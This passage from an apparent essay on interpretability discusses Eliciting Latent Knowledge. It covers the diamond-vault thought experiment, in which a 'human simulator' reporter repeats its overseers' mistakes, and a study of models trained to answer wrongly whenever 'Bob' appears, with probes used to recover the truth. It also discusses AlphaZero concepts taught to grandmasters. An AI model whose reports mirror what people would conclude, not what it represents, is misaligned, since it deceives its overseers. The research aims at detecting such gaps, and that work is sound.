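Every method that turns activations into sentences faces a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A person looking at the image would think the diamond was safe, but the system may represent the theft, because it needed to work out what the thief would do in order to predict the image. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

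People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, or think they do. Two very different reporters would give the same answers in those cases. A direct translator finds the part of the system's state that represents the diamond and reports what it represents. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera image. Their answers differ only when the image would fool people, and there are no correct labels for those cases to train on. If a few thefts have already fooled the people who wrote the labels, training will favour the simulator, because it repeats their mistakes.

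Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued that whether the translator is simpler, and so more likely to be favoured by training, depends on how the system represents the world. If the system has something like the concept of a diamond, translation may be easy. If it represents the vault in terms that match no human concept, translating each answer takes a lot of work, while imitating a person takes no more work than before. They looked for training methods that would favour the translator even in the worst case, and found a counterexample to each one.

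The household assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the family trains a reporter on camera images, labelling each "milk" or "no milk" from what they can see. If someone puts an empty carton back on the shelf, the family will label the image "milk", even though the assistant may have noticed that nobody has bought any since someone poured the last cup. If the reporter answers "milk", it gives the family the same answer they would have reached from the image themselves.

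Work since 2021 has defined the problem more precisely but has not solved it. Burns and colleagues tried to do without human labels by looking for directions in a model's activations that give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that many properties besides truth also reverse under negation, such as whether a character in the text would agree with the statement. When they made a character's opinion prominent in the prompt, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth.

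*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) had more success. The researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts without it. On prompts with "Bob", the best probes usually gave the right answer even though the model gave the wrong one. They recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy scores between the two kinds of prompt, and 75 per cent on questions harder than any they were trained on. These models had learned to answer correctly in one setting and wrongly in another, so they already represented the right answer in a form close to the one the probes had learned. Probing a vault system that has no concept of a diamond would be much harder.

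The problem also requires something definite to report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu count a reporter as failing only when its answer is unambiguously wrong, which is sensible if the diamond is either in the vault or gone. But that standard doesn't settle what a reporter should say about a carton with two spoonfuls of milk. Even a perfect translator would have to choose between "milk" and "no milk", and perhaps neither answer would better match what the assistant represents.

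### Teaching without a definition

People sometimes pass on a concept by example when they can't define it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself until it was far stronger than any human. They suspected it had concepts that human players lacked.

To find these concepts, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had considered, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it could be taught and was new. To test whether it could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions where the direction was especially active, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's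 games with human ones.

Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first looked for the best move in a set of positions without help, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a definition of these concepts. All four did better at the end than at the beginning, and Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lacked but can learn.

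Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the puzzles, and a comparison group that had studied unrelated positions would help rule this out. But the earlier test on the weaker network shows that a learner could take something from the examples and apply it elsewhere. The process resembles Recanati's account of how a child learns the word "milk" from situations rather than from a list of conditions.

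AlphaZero's judgement that a particular move is best might count as a belief, but its truth conditions are easy to state. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a best move is one that leads to the best result available. These truth conditions are clear even though, in most positions, nobody can work out which result that is. Nobody could define the pattern by which AlphaZero recognised good moves, but people often have beliefs with definite contents on grounds they can't describe. A doctor, for example, may see that a patient is ill before she can say which signs she noticed.

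The undefined pattern would be part of the content only if AlphaZero or the grandmasters also judged that a position had the pattern. Choosing a good move does not require that judgement, just as balancing on a bicycle does not require a belief about angles. The study measured the moves the grandmasters chose, so it is evidence that a skill passed from the program to the players. To attribute the further belief, one would want the players to agree on which new positions have the pattern, including positions where it does not affect the best move. They should also be able to deny that a position has it, and to work out what would change if it did. If they could do all this, they might have a shared concept that they could use in beliefs before anyone had defined it.
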